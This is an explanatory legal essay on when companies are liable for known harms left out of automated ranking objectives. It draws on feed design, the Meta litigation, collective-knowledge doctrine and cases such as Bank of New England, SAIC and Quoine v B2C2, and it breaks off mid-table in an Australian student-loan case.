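# Company liability when known harms are left out of an optimizer's objective

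## What does it mean to know of a harm and leave it out of the objective?

Company liability for known harms covers what a business owes people injured by its products when its own staff knew of the danger. Much of this law developed around physical goods such as drugs and machinery. In the 2020s, American courts began applying it to products run continuously by automated systems, especially social media feeds. A company's researchers may find that such a product harms some users while the software keeps selecting whatever increases viewing time, speed or revenue. Courts then have to decide what the company knew, what it had to do about the harm, and what it must pay.

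In one large dispute of this kind, the attorneys general of 29 US states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They allege that Meta built features it knew to be harmful to young users and hid that knowledge from the public. On 29 June 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

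### How a feed chooses

An optimizer is an automated system that chooses outputs so as to maximise a measured score, and that score is its objective. A social media feed works this way. When a user opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts, predicts what this user would do with each one, combines the predictions into a single number per post and puts the highest numbers at the top. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, meaning actions such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which grew out of a workshop of platform staff and academics. The core of an objective can be very short. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) gives a formula from leaked TikTok documents:

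score = P(like) × w₁ + P(comment) × w₂ + E(playtime) × w₃ + P(play) × w₄

P stands for a predicted probability, E for an expected amount, and each w for a weight that people at the company choose. Suppose a 14-year-old would watch one video at three in the morning and another, for just as long, on a Sunday afternoon. If the other predictions match too, the videos get the same score, because the formula has no term that separates them. (Full ranking systems often carry hundreds of further terms, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, and *Bonsai* (2025) describes platforms adding signals other than engagement.)

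Harm can enter such a system as a constraint or as a penalty. A constraint is a limit that the optimizer may not cross, whatever the gain in score. A penalty is an amount subtracted from the score for each unit of predicted harm. Both are technically possible, since *Bridging Systems* (2023) lists the chance that a post will harm the user, as a financial scam would, among the things recommenders commonly predict. The ranking code that X released in January 2026 has something close to a penalty. According to PPC Land, it gives negative weights to the predicted chance that a user will block, mute or report. Those weights push down posts that people reject, but they do little about compulsive use, because a teenager who cannot put the phone down is not rejecting the posts.

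### Two designs

A hypothetical company randomly assigns teenagers to one of two designs of its feed. Under design A, they spend an average of 50 minutes a day in the app, and 8% later report in a survey that they have lost control over their use. Under design B, they spend an average of 48 minutes, and 5% report losing control. The survey result is a harm finding, meaning a result from the company's own research that its product harms, or probably harms, some people.

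Which design wins depends entirely on what the company has put into the score.

| Rule for choosing | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | 50 | 48 | A |
| Minutes, with a cap of 6% on loss of control | ruled out | 48 | B |
| Minutes, less 0.5 per percentage point | 46 | 45.5 | A |
| Minutes, less 1 per percentage point | 42 | 43 | B |

The turning point for the penalty is easy to work out. B costs two minutes and saves three percentage points, so B wins once each point is worth more than two-thirds of a minute, about 0.67. Below that price A still wins. A company with a penalty of 0.5 could truthfully tell a court that its objective takes loss of control into account, and it would ship the same design as a company that had never heard of the problem. A cap of 9% would be just as idle. (Choosing the right cap or price for a real feed is a harder, mathematical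 matter.)

Among a million teenagers, choosing A means 30,000 more report losing control, in return for two more minutes a day from the average user. A company can make this trade without anyone intending it. If the score counts only minutes, each additional percentage point of teenagers who report losing control has zero weight by default.

### The path of a finding

For the company to ship B, the survey result has to go from a researcher into a report, through a product review and a launch decision, and then into the objective. It can be dropped at any of these steps, and different people have it at each one.

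At first only the research team has the finding, in a spreadsheet and a draft chart. The team may doubt its sample, lose its budget or move on to a question a manager prefers. Once someone writes the report, it becomes a company document, and everyone with access could know the result, even if they never open the file. Many reports reach only other researchers. Others reach product staff in softened form, with "this design raises loss of control" changed to "some teens would like more control".

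During product review, product managers, safety staff and lawyers may honestly object that survey answers are self-reports and that "loss of control" may not amount to an injury. Or they may accept the finding but give other work priority.

An executive or a committee usually makes the launch decision after looking at the results of an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues write that such experiments typically run for one to two weeks and track measures such as clicks and impressions, and that ranking changes seldom affect well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. This is partly because smaller effects require larger samples. At the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall from 8% to 5% takes roughly 1,050 survey answers per design, and detecting a fall from 8% to 7.5% takes about 45,000. So the results used to approve a launch tend to miss a harm that is real but small per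 user, even where a slower study has established it.

A short test can also exaggerate how much a safety measure reduces engagement. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group, so a two-week test would have recorded only the loss.

The engineers who set the weights come last. They can enter a harm only if someone gives them a quantity they can measure and a cap or penalty to apply to it. The optimizer uses only its inputs and weights, so a report on a shared drive does not by itself change its results.

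"The objective" is ambiguous inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels: the headline goals of a team or the whole firm; team goals, measured over six to twelve months against users who did not get the new features; the metrics for a launch; and the ranking function that scores individual posts. A company can adopt teenage well-being as a headline goal and leave it out of the ranking function. An executive who testifies that the firm pursued well-being and an engineer who testifies that the code maximised watch time may then both be telling the truth.

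Findings also skip the steps between what an executive knows and what the optimizer is set to do. In the Meta case, the court cited 2019 emails that sent research on problematic use directly to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Such an email informs the person who reads it, but does not itself change a weight in the optimizer's objective.

### What a claim can rest on

No general rule of American law makes it unlawful merely to leave a finding out of an objective. Congress has considered a duty of care for platforms that minors use, but the child-safety package that the House passed by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026 did not include one (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August, a Senate committee sent its own bill to the floor (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Liability must therefore rest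 on existing claims, which require something other than the omission, such as a dangerous design, a missing warning or a false statement.

The states sued Meta for deception, unfair practices and breach of COPPA, the federal statute on children's online privacy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that their claims were limited by Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from being treated as publishers of what others post. The court confined the claims to appearance-altering features, features for restricting time on the platform, and Instagram's multiple-accounts function, a list that does not include the ranking objective.

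Negligence is the broadest of the existing claims. A plaintiff has to show a legal duty to use care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused. According to *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, the judge, not the jury, decides whether a duty exists. In California, everyone owes ordinary care by default. Knowing of a danger does not by itself create a duty, because nobody has a general obligation to rescue a stranger or, without some special relationship, to guard against what third parties do. The no-rescue rule does not apply when the defendant put the other person in peril. For a feed, whether the company owes a duty depends largely on whether the danger comes from its design or from what other users post.

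Juries normally decide breach. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), jurors in a design case weigh what the maker knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of reducing it. The invented company's experiment measured much of this, with three percentage points of lost control as the harm and two minutes a day as the burden. The company could argue that the burden also includes lost revenue and engineering work.

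The notes to the same instruction come closest to a rule about omissions. They quote a California appeal court's view that a failure to test a product "cannot, standing alone, cause any injury" if the maker designs it safely, builds it safely and warns adequately. By similar reasoning, a term missing from an objective hurts nobody until it leads to a harmful design, so a plaintiff has to base the claim on that design or on the failure to warn about it.

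The company's percentages are least useful to the plaintiff in proving causation. The breach must be a substantial factor in the plaintiff's own harm. Of every eight teenagers who lose control under A, five would be expected to do so under B as well. The survey alone therefore links only three in eight cases (37.5%) to the choice of A, which is short of "more likely than not". The plaintiff would need evidence about their own use, or would have to argue that B was also too dangerous.

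### Levels of knowledge

Claims also differ in how much the company must have known. The lowest level is constructive knowledge, where courts treat a company as knowing what it should have known. This is enough for negligence, which includes a duty to test. If a careful company would have asked teenagers about loss of control before shipping A, not having asked is no defence.

Recklessness, wilful blindness and actual knowledge rank above it. The US Supreme Court distinguished them in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, in a passage that the Vermont Legislature (2024) has reprinted. A reckless defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk. A wilfully blind one believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and so can almost be said to have known. If a small pilot survey points to a serious problem with A, and the vice-president in charge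 reads it and launches anyway, that looks like recklessness. If the same vice-president expects the full survey to confirm the problem and cancels it so that no figure will exist, that is wilful blindness. A vice-president who simply never thought to commission a survey is not wilfully blind. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a jury instruction for criminal trials, excludes defendants who were simply careless or foolish.

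The wording varies by area of law. For fraud on federal programmes, the US Supreme Court, in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), described deliberate ignorance as awareness of a "substantial risk", which sounds like less than a high probability. The definition of recklessness quoted in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. "Recklessness" Explained* covers people who had reason to know facts that would have led a reasonable person to see the danger, even if they did not see it themselves.

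Actual knowledge, the simplest level to define, means that the vice-president has read the 8% and 5% figures and approves A. It still matters which fact the vice-president knew. Knowing that 8% of teenagers report a loss of control is different from knowing that the design causes it, and for a deception claim the company must have known that its public statements were false. Meta argued that its speakers could not have known their denials of addictiveness were false while the science was unsettled. The court left that question to trial, citing evidence that the executives may have known individually. The level of knowledge can also determine what a company pays. By Meta's count, the deception laws of thirteen of the states require some form of knowledge, and both sides agreed that civil penalties in Colorado require showing that the company acted "knowingly or recklessly".

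All of these definitions were written to describe one person's state of mind. But in the hypothetical company, the researcher who knows the 8% figure, the vice-president who approves the launch and the engineer who sets the weights are three different people.

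## When does a company know what its employees know?

If one of those three people knows everything a claim requires, American courts will usually hold that the company knows it too. Lawyers call this imputation. A related rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), makes a company liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The employee doesn't have to be senior. The researcher learned the 8% figure at work, so the company knows it, even if no manager opens the report.

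Imputation alone cannot establish a company's knowledge when that knowledge is divided among employees. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives an example in which Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. The company has made a false statement, but neither employee knew the statement was false. A prosecution that relies on *respondeat superior* fails because at least one employee must satisfy every element of the crime, including the state of mind.

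Some courts have responded with the doctrine of collective knowledge, whose leading case involved a bank. The doctrine treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know.

### The Bank of New England

Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals at one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he wrote two to four cheques to cash, each for less than $10,000, and handed them over together. The teller then gave him the total in one payment, which was always more than $10,000. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above that amount within fifteen days. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

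Failing to report was a felony if the bank did it wilfully and as part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that the bank knew of its duty and meant to disregard it. The bank argued, among other things, that the failures were accidents or mistakes.

The trial judge told the jurors that the bank knew it had to report such withdrawals if any employee had learned this at work. The judge also told them that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B knew another and C a third, the bank knew all three, even if nobody had ever put them together.

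She gave a different pair of alternatives for wilfulness. The bank acted wilfully if one of its employees did, or if its failure to file resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". Jurors were to judge its indifference by what it had done to teach its staff the law, check that they obeyed it, respond to warnings and carry out its own policies. This evidence concerns how the bank ran itself, so jurors could use it without adding one employee's state of mind to another's.

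The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts and acquitted everyone else, including McDonough and two former head tellers. On appeal, the bank argued that the instruction had invited jurors to convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, rejected that argument in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Judge Bownes wrote for the court that large companies divide duties and knowledge into small components, so a collective knowledge instruction was "not only proper but necessary".

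The evidence was much stronger than the image of scattered fragments suggests. A May 1983 memo to every branch manager and head teller required them to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. The branch manual contained similar instructions, and a bank auditor had discussed the obligation with both head tellers. Staff thought the withdrawals were odd and speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker. One teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

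That last piece of testimony has shaped how later lawyers read the case. Nyquist and colleagues argue that the conviction seemingly rested on the head teller's own wilfulness, which would make this an ordinary *respondeat superior* case despite its long discussion of collective knowledge. Their reading fits one withdrawal better than the other thirty, and the jury had acquitted the same head teller of aiding the offence. Bownes also gave a separate ground, that jurors could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. The decision therefore allows a conviction without any single guilty employee, but on facts where the bank had a specific legal duty and had reminded itself of it several times.

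### Truckers and gas pipelines

Bownes took the doctrine largely from prosecutions of trucking companies. In the older cases, from the 1950s and 1960s, the companies had written records that showed the violations, and courts held that a company with the means to detect an infraction knew about it. This standard is close to constructive knowledge.

Judge Dalton's opinion in *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc.* (1974), the fullest of the trucking opinions, concerns two sick drivers. Federal rules forbade a carrier to let anyone drive while too ill to drive safely. T.I.M.E.-D.C., worried about absenteeism, had begun sending drivers who called in sick a letter recording an unexcused absence. A doctor's note would cancel the letter, but the company explained this only by word of mouth, and the drivers disputed that anyone had told them. In September 1972, a driver's wife called the dispatcher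 and said her husband had hurt his back. He heard about the letter, called back and went to work. In October, another driver's wife reported that he had an ear infection, and the same thing happened. That driver drove 110 miles, vomited and ended up in a hospital emergency room.

Dalton acquitted the company over the September driver but convicted it over the October one. The dispatcher had heard about an illness both times, but by the second incident the drivers' union had filed a grievance about the letters, so the company also had notice that its policy was worrying drivers in general. The company needed both facts to know that a sick driver who asked for his shift back might be acting under pressure. Dalton found that the company's "hands-off" attitude to a safety duty the law had placed on it was wilful, and imposed a $100 penalty.

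This case is the closest of the older ones to a case about an automated product. The company set up an incentive, had evidence of what it did to people, and kept it in place, none of which required anyone there to want a feverish man on the road.

The largest modern test followed a gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, on 9 September 2010. The blast killed eight people and injured 58, according to Solow's *What Does A Corporation Have to "Know" To Be Criminally Prosecuted?*. Prosecutors charged the pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), with knowingly and wilfully breaking federal pipeline safety rules and with obstructing the investigation. They told the grand jury that it could base the charges on the actions of all the company's employees. PG&E asked the judge to dismiss the indictment. According to Courthouse News, its lawyer argued that collective knowledge cannot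 show specific intent.

In December 2015 the judge refused, reasoning that prosecutors had not asked the grand jury to "aggregate innocent pieces of information" and that jurors could consider whether employees had together known of a legal duty and disregarded it. In August 2016 a trial jury convicted PG&E on five safety counts and one obstruction count, and acquitted it on six others. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Petition for Summons for Offender Under Supervision* (2019) records a sentence of five years' probation and a $3 million fine. The US Department of Justice announced that the company also had to accept an outside compliance monitor and do 10,000 hours of community service.

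Accounts conflict on what the PG&E verdict established. Law Journal Newsletters' *In the Courts* (2016) reported that the government had proved wilfulness without proving that any particular employee had a guilty mind. Solow, a former federal prosecutor, called it the first adjudicated case in decades to convict a company on a theory of collective intent. But Nyquist and colleagues, citing the order itself, report that the final jury instruction allowed a finding of wilfulness only if a particular employee had acted wilfully. If they are right, the jury could combine what different employees knew but had to find intent in one person.

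They also point out that the trucking cases on which the PG&E judge relied had three things in common: the company was under an affirmative regulatory duty, "wilful" meant something less than intending to break the law, and the facts suggested deliberate disregard. For a social media feed, the duty is the hardest of these to establish, because Congress has imposed none over compulsive use.

### Why courts will not add up intent

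Most courts that have considered the collective knowledge doctrine accept at most half of it. They may let a plaintiff pool facts known to different employees, but they generally refuse to turn pooled facts, each held innocently, into a guilty state of mind. In 1988, in a case against the rating company Standard & Poor's, a federal court in New York wrote that a company charged with collective knowledge does not therefore have a culpable state of mind that no single employee has. In the tobacco litigation in 2009, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, said it was "dubious of the legal soundness" of the theory that a company intends to defraud whenever its public statements contradict its employees' accumulated knowledge.

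The same court explained its reasons most fully a year later, in Judge Tatel's opinion in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company (SAIC) was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive materials and had certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for firms on a project to recycle such materials. The government sued under the False Claims Act, the statute against defrauding federal programmes, and the trial judge told jurors to treat everything that SAIC's employees knew as "one collective pool of information". The jury found for the government, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million. The jury awarded only $78 for breach of contract, so almost all of the judgment depended on the finding that SAIC had acted knowingly.

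Tatel ordered a new trial. Under the Act, a person acts knowingly if they have actual knowledge or act with deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. An honest communication failure is none of these, but the pool instruction allowed a jury to punish it as if it were, based on what the opinion called "loose constructive knowledge". The jury could do so even if nobody at SAIC knew of both the commission's contract and the other work and the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts.

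SAIC still faced possible liability, however, because Tatel thought the evidence was strong enough for a jury to find that individual employees had known of the conflicts. The opinion also addressed Bownes's concern that companies could escape liability by dividing up knowledge. If a company's structure kept it from learning facts that made its claims false, a plaintiff may use that structure to show deliberate ignorance or recklessness. The plaintiff must prove that the company was at fault for not knowing, and cannot simply combine what different employees knew.

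An older US Supreme Court decision, *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), supports the same caution. The newspaper had published an advertisement that stories in its own files showed to be inaccurate. The Court held that the presence of those stories in the files did not establish that the *Times* knew the advertisement was inaccurate. The plaintiff had to show the state of mind of the people responsible for publishing it. Solow reads the decision as rejecting collective knowledge in general, but it is safer to read it as a rule about libel, where the constitutional protection of speech sets a higher standard for liability. Still, an unread research report on a shared drive is in much the same position as those stories.

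The Justice Department has meanwhile narrowed its approach to prosecuting companies. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its Criminal Division, said that foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories". In December Galeotti and the deputy attorney general said more broadly that prosecutors should generally seek a corporate resolution only when they could also charge an individual. The policy allows exceptions and does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, who have brought most of the social media cases. Nyquist and colleagues still warn companies not to appear to exploit their own information silos.

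### Who has to know that a statement is false?

Securities fraud is the area where courts have worked out most carefully whose state of mind counts when a company says something untrue. Investors must show scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness. Since 1995, their complaint has also had to state facts that create a strong inference of scienter. The question of collective scienter is whether a company can have scienter when no individual at the company does.

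The strictest answer comes from the Fifth Circuit in *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004). That court considers only the knowledge of the official who made or issued the statement and of anyone who ordered it, approved it, or supplied information or wording for it. If the hypothetical company tells investors that its feed does not encourage compulsive use, and the finance chief who signs the statement has never seen the survey, the researcher's knowledge is irrelevant under *Southland*. It becomes relevant if the researcher helped draft the statement.

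The Second Circuit, in New York, is more flexible about identifying the person at fault. In *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital* (2008), a case about bonds backed by mobile-home loans, it held that investors can plead a company's scienter without pleading it against a particular executive. But their facts must still strongly suggest that someone whose intent counts as the company's acted with scienter, so they cannot establish it by combining what several innocent people knew. The complaint against Dynex did not meet this standard.

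In the same year Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit in a suit against the equipment maker Tellabs, offered a hypothetical that is now a standard reference. Suppose General Motors announced that it had sold one million SUVs in 2006, when the true number was zero. A court could infer corporate scienter without knowing who wrote the announcement, because a claim that dramatic would have been approved by officials who knew enough about the business to see that it was false. The inference still depends on a real person who approved the statement knowing it was false, and the size of the lie only makes it safe to assume that such a person exists. Some lawyers nevertheless treat the hypothetical as an endorsement of collective scienter. A statement that ignores a three-point difference in a survey of teenagers is far less dramatic. Senior people could approve it in good faith,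 so a plaintiff would need evidence of who had read the survey.

### The ruling on Meta's speakers

The same dispute arose in the states' case against Meta. The statements that the attorneys general call deceptive include two made to Congress in 2021. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, disagreed with calling the products addictive. Meta argued that even if some employees believed the opposite, the court could not impute their belief to the speakers. It cited a 2014 decision by a federal court in Colorado, which held that fraud requires more than a statement that is false in light of all the knowledge imputed to the company.

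The US District Court for the Northern District of California neither accepted nor rejected that argument in its order of 29 June 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers pointed to emails, a staff message and Mark Zuckerberg's testimony, and found enough evidence that Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Davis "may have had individualized knowledge" of the platforms' addictiveness. If each speaker may have known, the claim can go to trial on ordinary imputation, without combining what different employees knew.

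"May have" is a low bar because, at this stage, a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side resisting the motion, here the states. The evidence on the three executives is uneven. Zuckerberg agreed under oath that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. The order cites an email as evidence against Davis. It mentions "issues we are seeing crop up, such as around addiction", which a jury could read as showing that Davis knew of a problem or as a safety chief's list of topics.

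The question the judge left open matters more for statements without a named speaker. In 2018 Meta told the BBC that wanting something to be addictive does not factor into its design process at any stage. If the states rely on that statement under a state law that requires knowledge, a court will have to decide whose knowledge counts. Under the approach in *Southland*, the states would have to find out who drafted and approved the statement. Under full collective knowledge, they could use any employee's memo that contradicted it.

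### When the executive is the defendant

The 2026 order used what Zuckerberg knew as evidence against Meta. Two years earlier the same judge, Gonzalez Rogers, had ruled that private plaintiffs in 25 suits over harm to young users could not hold him personally liable. The plaintiffs alleged that he had been warned about the risks and had directed the company's efforts to conceal them. In April 2024 she rejected the theory that Zuckerberg, as the trusted public face of Meta, personally owed each user a duty to disclose what the company knew. In November she dismissed the remaining claims against him because the plaintiffs had not said specifically enough what he had done, and control over a company's activity is not enough by itself for personal liability. The claims against Meta continued.

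The two rulings are consistent because the law imputes an employee's knowledge to the company but does not make the chief executive liable just because the company is. Officers are liable for wrongs in which they personally take part. If the vice-president in the hypothetical company reads the survey and then writes a public denial of it, an injured user might sue the vice-president as well as the company. It would be much harder to hold a vice-president liable for merely running the division that ships design A.

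Criminal law has an exception, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which Solow mentions as one way to hold individuals liable where knowledge is imperfect. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that his job gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, not that he had meant any harm. The doctrine covers a narrow class of public-welfare offences, mainly in food and drug law, and does not obviously apply to the ranking of posts.

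### The researcher and the engineer

Now take the hardest version of the hypothetical company, with no well-informed vice-president in it. The researcher knows the survey result, and the engineer knows that the objective counts only minutes. They work on different floors and have never spoken. Nobody in the company knows that it is about to ship the more harmful design. (Whether a prediction stored inside the software could count as the company's knowledge is a different problem.)

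The split hardly matters for a negligence claim, since a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have shown the survey to whoever sets the weights. It matters when a claim or a penalty requires actual knowledge or a more culpable state of mind. A court that followed *Bank of New England* would treat the company as knowing both facts. It would then consider wilfulness separately, asking whether the company had any procedure for getting research into launch decisions and what it did when earlier reports came in. A court that followed Tatel would not add the facts together, but would ask whether the separation was deliberate or reckless.

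Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein made the best-known case against adding in a 1997 article, *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge*. They warned that the rule "could in fact punish a company for its negligence" (quoted in Diamantis, *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge*). In the example of the two floors, if the survey never reached the engineer because a mailing list was out of date, the company was careless. Legislatures punish knowledge more heavily than carelessness because it is worse to go ahead with a harm one knows about. Collective knowledge would treat the company with the outdated mailing list as knowing about the harm, just like a company whose managers discussed the 8% and went ahead anyway.

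Defenders of the doctrine answer, with Bownes, that companies could otherwise escape liability by dividing up the work. Solow replies that wilful blindness already covers this, since prosecutors can charge a company when an employee has deliberately kept it from learning the truth. Wilful blindness does cover deliberate arrangements, but it doesn't cover a separation that nobody intended as a shield and nobody fixed. Research and engineering are usually separated for ordinary reasons such as budgets and reporting lines. A typical company that ships design A would most likely fall into this gap, with more fault than in the case of the stale mailing list and less than in the case of the cancelled survey.

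Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks both camps overlook that adding facts together does not produce the conclusion that follows from them. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, Diamantis (2019) asks the reader whether $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 make five dollars. Most people have all the information but don't know the total is $4.94 until they work it out. Likewise, suppose one bank teller knows of a $5,500 withdrawal, a second knows of another $5,500 withdrawal by the same customer, and a third employee knows the $10,000 reporting rule. Strict addition gives the bank these three facts, but somebody still has to infer from them that the bank must file a report.

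So in Diamantis's view, the collective knowledge doctrine achieves almost nothing as judges usually state it, but has no clear limit as they apply it. Judges treat the company as knowing what can be inferred from the facts as well as the facts themselves, and endless inferences follow from what a large workforce knows. In the hypothetical company, the inference is short. The objective picks A and A does more harm, so the objective picks the more harmful design. In a real company, with a large archive of studies and a ranking system of several hundred terms, one could in principle always deduce some harmful combination. A federal court in Pennsylvania observed that imputing everything known by every employee, down to the newest recruit, "would likely paralyze a corporation".

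Diamantis proposes two variables for deciding whether a company knew something. The first, which the 2019 article calls effort, is what it would have cost the company to build and run a system that gathered the scattered facts, drew the inference and presented it to an employee. The second, obviousness, depends on how peer companies would have handled the same information. The cheaper the system and the more common it is among peers, the more willing a court should be to conclude that the company knew.

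The hypothetical company does badly on effort, because a line on the launch form asking for any research on the design would have brought the survey and the score together with almost no work. Tracing the effect of each study through every weight in a live ranking system would take a great deal of work, and a company that failed to do that would have a much better case. Obviousness is harder to apply. If other platforms routinely show such research to the people who approve launches, that counts against the company. If the whole industry keeps its researchers and ranking engineers apart, the comparison with peers favours every firm, including those that could have fixed the problem by adding a line to a form.

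The proposal does not fully escape Hagemann and Grinstein's objection either. Courts decide negligence in a very similar way, by weighing the cost of a precaution against what others in the trade do, so a company could still be held to "know" something because it was careless with its paperwork. Diamantis accepts a kind of knowledge that comes in degrees, to give companies a reason to process what they have already learned. That is a large concession for anyone who thinks knowledge should mean the same thing for a company as for a person. But the law has to decide which inferences to count even for a person, and a vice-president who had both the survey and the scoring rule on their desk would have trouble persuading a jury that they had never connected the two.

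## Can a company know or intend what its optimizer does?

A vice-president who connected the survey with the scoring rule might still not want any teenager to lose control. Courts therefore have to decide separately whether the company knew the objective, whether it knew of the harm the objective produces, and whether it intended that harm.

It is usually easy to prove that a company knew its optimizer's objective, because people choose the weights and write them down. Whether it knew about the harm depends on the survey, or on complaints and other evidence that reached the company. Intent is the hardest to prove. If the survey had found that nobody lost control under either design, and the average times had stayed the same, the optimizer would still have chosen A, by 50 minutes to 48. The harm made no difference to the choice, so it is hard to argue that the harm was the purpose. Recklessness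 or knowledge fits better, since both cover people who go ahead despite a harm they do not want.

American tort law blurs the line between knowing and intending. A comment in the second *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, treats people who are substantially certain of a result as if they had desired it (quoted in Ayres and Balkin 2024, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*). A company that ships A to a million teenagers can be nearly certain that thousands more will report losing control, though it cannot know which ones. The third *Restatement* would limit the rule to harm to a particular victim or to someone in a small group in one area. Without some such limit, the law would treat every carmaker as intending the road deaths it can predict from statistics.

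### The programmer's state of mind

A cryptocurrency dispute in Singapore produced one of the fullest rulings on what a company knows when its software acts alone. B2C2, a trading firm, traded on Quoine's exchange using a program written mostly by Maxime Boonen, one of the firm's directors. The program based its prices on other traders' orders. Boonen added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders to set a price.

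In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which could no longer fetch outside prices. Orders on the exchange thinned out. The exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. In thirteen trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

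Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 knew it. But nobody at B2C2 had known of the trades when they happened. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked instead at what Boonen had known, because the program was deterministic (the same input always gave the same output) and did only what he had programmed it to do. The judges asked whether, when he wrote it, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was acting to exploit that mistake. They accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so the defence failed.

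Parts of this reasoning would apply to a feed. The judges thought it was enough for a programmer to have a type of mistake in mind, without foreseeing the exact one. By analogy, an engineer would not have to foresee which video will keep which teenager awake. The judges also said a court can take later knowledge into account if the programmer, or whoever runs the program, learns of the mistake and leaves the program running to take advantage of it.

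The focus on the programmer suits a learned system much less well. The court's definition of "deterministic" combines two properties that do not always occur together in machine learning. A trained ranking model can give the same output every time for the same input, although no programmer decided what that output would be. Engineers choose the objective and the data, and training produces the rule. If a court asked an engineer why the feed showed a particular video, the answer would be that the model predicted more watch time. A later Singapore article, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, discusses whose mental state counts when nobody can trace the output to a programmer's instruction. A court that considered only what people knew when they programmed the system would often find that nobody knew of any harm. The rule about later knowledge is more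 useful, because it requires only that someone running the system finds out what it does.

### Reading a state of mind from a system

Under the theory of systems intentionality developed by Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, a company's state of mind is found in the systems, policies and practices it adopts and keeps using, rather than in any individual. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, distinguishes general from specific intention. The company always has a general intention, because running a system is always deliberate. Whether it also intended a particular result depends on how the system works, including its default settings and the steps it leaves out. She presumes that a company knows the features its system needs to work, and the company must prove any claim of mistake.

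She gives the example of a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes. If the food processor broke down, the pancakes were a real mistake. But if the cook makes pancakes every week and never changes the recipe, we can sensibly conclude that the cook means to make them.

Two Australian judges reasoned this way in a case about student loans. Captain Cook College sold online courses, and the government paid the fees for each student still enrolled on a set date. The student then owed the government the fee plus 20%. Recruiters working on commission found most of the students, and some signed up people who did not understand the debt or could not do the course. The college had two safeguards. Its staff phoned applicants when the recruiter was not there, and withdrew students who never took part and could not be reached.

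Recruiters disliked these checks and began sending students elsewhere. On 7 September 2015 the college dropped both. The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) reports the following results.

| | Ten months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolments | 1,316 | 7,324 |
| Share of students charged a fee who never logged in | 27.9% | 86.5% |
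| Fees claimed for students who never logged in | A$2.0 million | A$46.1 million |

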